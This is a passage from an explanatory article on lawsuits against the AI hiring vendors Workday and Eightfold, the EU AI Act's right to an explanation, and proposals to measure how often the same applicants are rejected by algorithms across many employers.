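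Workday denies the claims and says its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. On November 10, 2026, it asked the judge not to let the applicants sue as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim alone, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed as a group claim in May 2025.

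Several of Workday's arguments concern whether its clients share an algorithm. The case covers three features, which Workday says came from two companies that trained them on different data. Each client decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that these features ever scored the great majority of people who joined the age claim.

Workday adds that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most people who join such a lawsuit were turned down, so rejections will be common at both groups of employers whatever the software did. A better test would compare the rejection rates of all similar applicants at the two groups. But Workday's argument shows why a long list of rejections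 can't prove that software caused them, just as Kyle Behm's seven rejections couldn't.

Judge Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anybody. Even a win for the applicants would not establish that correlated refusals are unlawful in themselves. A win would give a vendor good reason to remove an unlawful bias from a tool that many employers share, though it would not help someone whom the tool rejects everywhere for an odd but lawful reason.

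A lawsuit filed against Eightfold AI in January 2026 alleges that the company gathered data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from zero to five, and discarded those with low scores before any human saw their applications. The suit doesn't allege bias, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* instead claims that these practices broke the law that governs credit reports and two California laws.

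The applicants suing Eightfold argue that its assessments are consumer reports, so people should be told about them and be able to correct errors. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among Eightfold's customers. If several employers received the same false information from Eightfold, one correction could improve an applicant's chances with all of them. Corrections would not help an applicant whom the model rates poorly based on accurate information.

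Eightfold replies that it is not a consumer reporting agency and that the law does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 that was closer to the applicants' view, but later withdrew it. The case had moved to federal court and was still at an early stage in late April 2026, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

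### The right to an explanation in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, AI systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles them to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

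The Act as passed set August 2, 2026 as the start date for both this right and most duties of companies that supply or use high-risk systems. That date is now uncertain because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The proposal did not expressly postpone Article 86, but the right applies to the same list of high-risk uses, and companies will find it harder to explain a system before they are required to document it.

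An explanation can reveal a shared cause that a rejection letter leaves out. An applicant who learns from three employers that a gap in their work history lowered their score could address the gap in the next application. But each company has to explain only its own decision. It doesn't have to say which other employers use the same model, and Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to a second decision. An explanation is therefore most useful for preparing an appeal.

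### Measuring refusals across firms

*When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, observes that existing accountability rules focus on individual employers and are poorly suited to a tool used across a whole market. One example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor pool data from many employers in one audit, which can hide racial gaps at individual positions.

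Bommasani and colleagues propose that government agencies measure how often the same people are rejected across employers. US agencies mostly can't do this currently. Companies with at least 100 employees report their workers' demographics each year, but the reports contain only totals, so nobody can use them to follow a person from one employer to another. Agencies' legal powers also centre on protected traits such as race, sex and age, which excludes people whom software rejects everywhere for some other reason.

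Models from different companies can reject the same people, so counting vendors would not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can show the same applicant's results at many employers. Where privacy rules prevent this, surveys of how long people spend looking for work could give a rougher indication, though a long search can have many causes besides software.

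The pymetrics study shows that such measurement is possible, at least for one vendor that cooperated. It wouldn't need an enormous sample. If each position independently refused 42% of applicants, about 16 of every 500 people who applied to four positions would be refused by all four, compared with 50 at the rate in the pymetrics data. Deciding how much of that difference comes from applicants' abilities is harder, as it is with the pymetrics records.

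Linking records in this way reduces applicants' privacy, because somebody must be able to recognise the same applicant in several companies' files. Vendors also have little reason to volunteer their data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.
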